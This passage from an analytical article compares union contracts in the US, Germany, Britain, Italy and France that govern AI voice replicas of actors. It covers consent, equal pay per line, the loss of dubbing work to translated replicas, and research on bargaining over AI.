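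None of these explanations accounts for how often the texts use the same words. Netflix's German dubbing terms exempt dialogue changes needed for licensing or sale to a particular market, much as the 2023 Hollywood contract does. Both also permit similar edits, including noise reduction and changes to pitch and lip movement. The German terms even preserve uses allowed under "fair use", an American doctrine absent from German copyright law. In Britain, the strike rule quoted by Cedar News closely follows SAG-AFTRA's.

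Much of the wording therefore seems to depend on which contract the employers had already signed elsewhere. Equity benefited by using the American terms as a minimum. BFFS did less well, because its screen actors got a translation exception like Hollywood's in 2025, a year before SAG-AFTRA persuaded the studios to drop the Hollywood one. The Italians took little from the American text, which was only weeks old when they signed, and their clause is the only one of the six that bans training outright.

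### What equal pay can do

An employer has much less reason to use a replica that costs as much as the actor, which is why employers pay a session fee for every 300 lines in games and a daily rate for replaced work in film. The fees do match in games, where 900 lines at late 2026 rates cost $3,882 whether a replica speaks them or an actor records them in three sessions.

How much of the saving equal pay removes depends on the actors' share of the budget. Five Italian associations attributed 80 per cent of a dubbing company's costs to pay, but that figure also covers directors, adapters, assistants and sound engineers. Suppose a dub costs 100,000 euros and actors receive half of the 80,000 spent on pay. A company that replaces them at full rates saves nothing on their 40,000 euros, but it can still try to cut the other 60,000 by doing without the recording sessions and the people who run them.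 On those figures, equal pay removes 40 per cent of the largest possible saving.

Davis+Gilbert, a law firm that represents employers, also expects more game producers to turn to AI tools, with potential cost savings, despite the prices in the new contract. A company also saves time, since it can change a line on a Sunday night without checking whether the actor is free.

Minimums still matter because an individual actor cannot agree to less. Without one, a company can ask several actors in turn until one accepts a low offer, then quote that fee to the next. The American game contract sets no minimum for some replicas made from outside material, and German dubbing has no minimum for any replica.

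A price on replicas can also push a company towards a synthetic voice that copies nobody. A game studio that owes $3,882 for a replica of an actor owes no actor anything for a synthetic voice, since the game contract does not limit synthetic voices. Equal pay for replicas therefore needs to be paired with a rule on synthetic voices. The advertising contract charges for them, and the film contract calls for producers to justify them. Union leaders expect the film provision to confine synthetic performers to a few unusual cases, according to RedShark News.

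### One consent, ten languages

Consent protects the person copied but does little for colleagues who lose work to the copy. This is clearest in translation, where the two groups live in different countries and usually belong to different unions.

For example, the American actress who plays one of the two sisters in the series agrees to let a replica of her voice speak her lines in ten languages. The ten actresses who have dubbed the part until now, one in each language, lose it, probably for as long as the series runs. If the part has 60 lines an episode and a season has ten episodes, a French dubbing actress loses 3,600 euros a season at the 2023 union rate. If the other nine earned the same, the ten would lose 36,000 euros a season between them.

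The studio does not need permission from any of the ten voice actors, and they have no claim under their own contracts, because it has not copied their voices. Hollywood's equal-pay rule does not seem to cover translated scenes, so the American actress may get only what she can negotiate. The studio replaces the ten paid jobs by getting her consent, which might cost it nothing.

Suppose the rest of the cast signs too, and 12 dubbing actors normally cover the whole cast in each language, with some voicing several small parts. The studio would then no longer need 120 bookings a season.

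That figure is an upper limit, because the studio might not have paid for dubs in all ten languages. If it would have paid for only six, the actress's replica displaces six people, and viewers of the other four languages gain a version they would not have had. Adapters and directors might also keep some of their work, since somebody has to check the translation and judge the result.

The American actress's consent was never meant to settle the interests of the ten. If she refuses, she may save their jobs, but only by accident. There is still a fair case for leaving the decision to her. It is her voice, a colleague in Munich has no obvious right to stop her from using it, and some viewers would rather hear her than a substitute.

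Two kinds of rule would directly address the dubbing actors' loss. One would require the union's agreement before a producer replaced a dubbing actor with a replica of anyone, as SAG-AFTRA's older model dubbing contract did. The other would require human actors for dubbing, as the French campaign wanted the law to do. A weaker option would be a payment like the advertising contract's, with the studio paying the dubbing actors' pension or health funds what the ten would have earned. No agreement in the table contains any such rule for translated replicas. The advertising payment applies only to synthetic performers, so it does not cover the replica of a real actress who consented.

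Unions that represent both screen actors and dubbing actors have to manage a conflict between their interests. In the newspaper *Politik & Kultur*, BFFS said that AI adjustment of lip movements could be quite helpful for dubbing into foreign languages. It can help dubbing actors by making a human dub look better, but a cloned voice makes the human dub unnecessary. BFFS has let Netflix use both techniques on its screen members.

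### Consent as a condition of the job

An actor's consent means less if the actor can lose the job by refusing. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that this could happen in Hollywood, and it has happened to German actors who refused Netflix's training clause.

The most promising of the contracts' several responses to this is a limit on advance consent. Under the American game contract, a company generally cannot ask in advance to use the replica in a later game. Waiting strengthens the actor's bargaining position. At the first audition the company can choose from hundreds of voices, so one refusal matters little. By the sequel, players know the character's voice, and replacing it might annoy them. But the exception for named franchises lets companies ask at the outset in many of the cases where waiting would help the actor most.

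Smaller rules reduce the pressure a little. According to DLA Piper, an advertiser must give an actor 48 hours' notice before work on a replica, or less if it hired the actor within that time. Two days is enough time to call an agent, but an actor who gets a form on the morning of the session may not have time to do so. In film, TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reported that from 2026 a producer needs an "articulable business reason" to scan a performer. Slator explained that game actors' consent lapses if the company's use no longer matches the description it gave.

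With minimum pay, an actor who signs under pressure at least earns the minimum if the company uses the replica. Limits on synthetic performers give a producer more reason to keep talking to an actor who says no, because the producer cannot easily substitute a synthetic one.

None of these rules appears to stop an employer from hiring someone else because an actor refused. A union could demand a rule that does, but it would be hard to enforce, since a casting director can always prefer another voice for artistic reasons.

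Taking the decision away from the individual actor gives stronger protection. Italy's training ban does this because an actor cannot waive it, at least until the unions and employers agree otherwise. The American advertising contract gives the decision on training to the union. An actor who wants to sell recordings for training now needs other people's permission. That seems a reasonable trade for most voice actors, since few can get much for such a licence on their own.

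### Research on bargaining over AI

Researchers have begun to compare negotiations over AI across industries. Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) studied cases of "social dialogue", meaning negotiation and consultation between workers' and employers' representatives, in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization, the United Nations' labour agency. The cases cover AI's effects on jobs and skills, the use of AI to manage staff, and conditions for workers who help build AI systems.

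They found that such talks were more effective where employers could not easily avoid them, where workers had support for a collective voice, and where unions' solidarity extended to a wide range of workers.

Voice acting fits these findings fairly well. Netflix avoided the German dispute by recasting roles, and the clause survived. Producers who want Italy's tax credit cannot avoid the consent rules so easily. Solidarity broke down in Germany, where the union and the association commissioned rival legal opinions. It has hardly existed between screen actors and the foreign dubbing actors whom the screen actors' replicas could replace.

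An employer who wants to avoid a union has usually had to find other workers, perhaps in another country, whom a union could try to organise. But a company that dubs a series with software may leave nobody to organise. France's dubbing decree can stop a distributor from moving the work abroad, but not from giving it to software. Case studies of dialogue with employers leave out most workplaces where employers refused to talk, so they cannot show how often bargaining over AI fails to start.

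Much other research concerns algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or assess work. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (2026), a literature review from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, finds that these practices are spreading and intensifying. Bologna (2026) discusses systems that assess workers' emotions and productivity, which can lead to discrimination. Employers who use AI this way still need the workers it supervises. Voice actors are bargaining over AI copies that can replace their future work, so a right to be consulted about software would give them little protection.

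### Have other occupations copied these terms?

The terms have spread quickly among performers. Italy's film actors got AI rules two weeks after the dubbing actors did, in their first national contract, which *Note sul contratto nazionale per gli attori e le attrici* discusses. In Wales, Equity members unanimously backed the new television agreement, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh TV performers secure landmark AI protections in new industry agreement*. American dubbing employers adopt whatever terms the Hollywood studios agree to on digital voices.

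Among non-performers, Italian dialogue adapters have the protection closest to the actors'. Article 22 limits the transfer of rights in their texts as it does for actors' voices, though they won this in the same contract as the actors. Hollywood's writers bargained over different AI issues. Under their 2023 contract, ratified about two months before the actors', AI output does not count as a writer's work and studios cannot require writers to use AI.

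There is little sign that other trades have copied the three core terms, which are consent to a replica, a price per unit of its output and a limit on reuse. These terms depend on listeners being able to recognise the person and on an employer being able to count what the copy produces. Many jobs lack these features. A translator's style is rarely recognisable enough to prove copying, and an office worker's output is seldom as easy to count as lines of dialogue.

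The package would suit people whose employers record them for other reasons, such as lecturers or call-centre staff. It could also have suited the ScotRail employee whose voice became the railway's AI announcer, though she was not a voice actor.
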